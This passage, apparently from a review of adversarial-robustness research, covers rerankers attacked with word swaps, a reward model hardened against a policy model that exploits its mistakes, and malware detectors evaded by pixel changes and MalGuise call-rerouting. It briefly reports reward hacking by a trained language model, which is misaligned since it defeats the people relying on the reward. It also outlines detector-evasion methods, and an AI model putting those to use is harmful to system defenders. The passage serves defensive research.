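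Combining the four methods worked better than joint training usually has on images. The combined reranker was close to the best specialist on most attacks, and its average quality on ordinary searches rose from 61.5 to 62.4. However, plausible word swaps still eventually succeeded 92.4% of the time. Tamber and colleagues allowed up to 512 rounds of edits because they found that smaller limits made models look more robust than they were. But after a hundred edits, an irrelevant passage might have become relevant, and moving it up would then be correct.

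A language model trained with a reward model also acts as an adversary to it, though nobody explicitly programs it to. Training favors answers that score highly, including bad answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes. Tamber and colleagues trained one language model with an ordinary reward model and another with a reward model that had undergone the combined training. In one comparison, a separate language model used as a judge preferred the second model's answers 46.1% of the time and the first's 39.9%, with ties for the rest. This is modest evidence that robustness transfers to an adversary not included in the combined training, though a judge's preferences measure robustness only indirectly.

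### Malware detectors

*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) tests whether robustness transfers between a norm ball and a list of changes that preserve a program's function. The detector classifies Windows programs by first converting them into images. One attack changes the image's pixel values within an $L_\infty$ ball. The other, MalGuise, alters the program by rerouting some of its function calls through added code that does nothing, so the malware still works.

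The $L_\infty$ attack with a radius of 2/255 evaded the undefended detector every time, and adversarial training against it reduced its success rate to as little as 3.2%. The MalGuise attack evaded the undefended detector 13% of the time, and training on its output reduced this to 3–5%. Neither defence reliably helped against the other attack. Detectors trained on MalGuise programs failed against every $L_\infty$ attack. At two of the three false-alarm rates tested, nearly all the $L_\infty$-trained detectors did no better against MalGuise than the undefended one, and some did worse.

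The first failure may not help malware authors, because a picture altered within an $L_\infty$ ball may not correspond to any working program. The second matters more for security, but the evidence for it is weaker. MalGuise was a poor attack on this detector to begin with, which left little room for improvement, and some monthly tests included as few as 54 programs. MalGuise succeeded more than 90% of the time against a different detector, so testing $L_\infty$ training on that detector would show more clearly whether it helps.

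Robustness didn't even carry over well from one radius to another. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, the most robust kind of detector, when trained at a radius of 2/255, missed an average of 70% of the malware altered within a radius of 8/255. The same kind of detector trained at 8/255 missed 9%.
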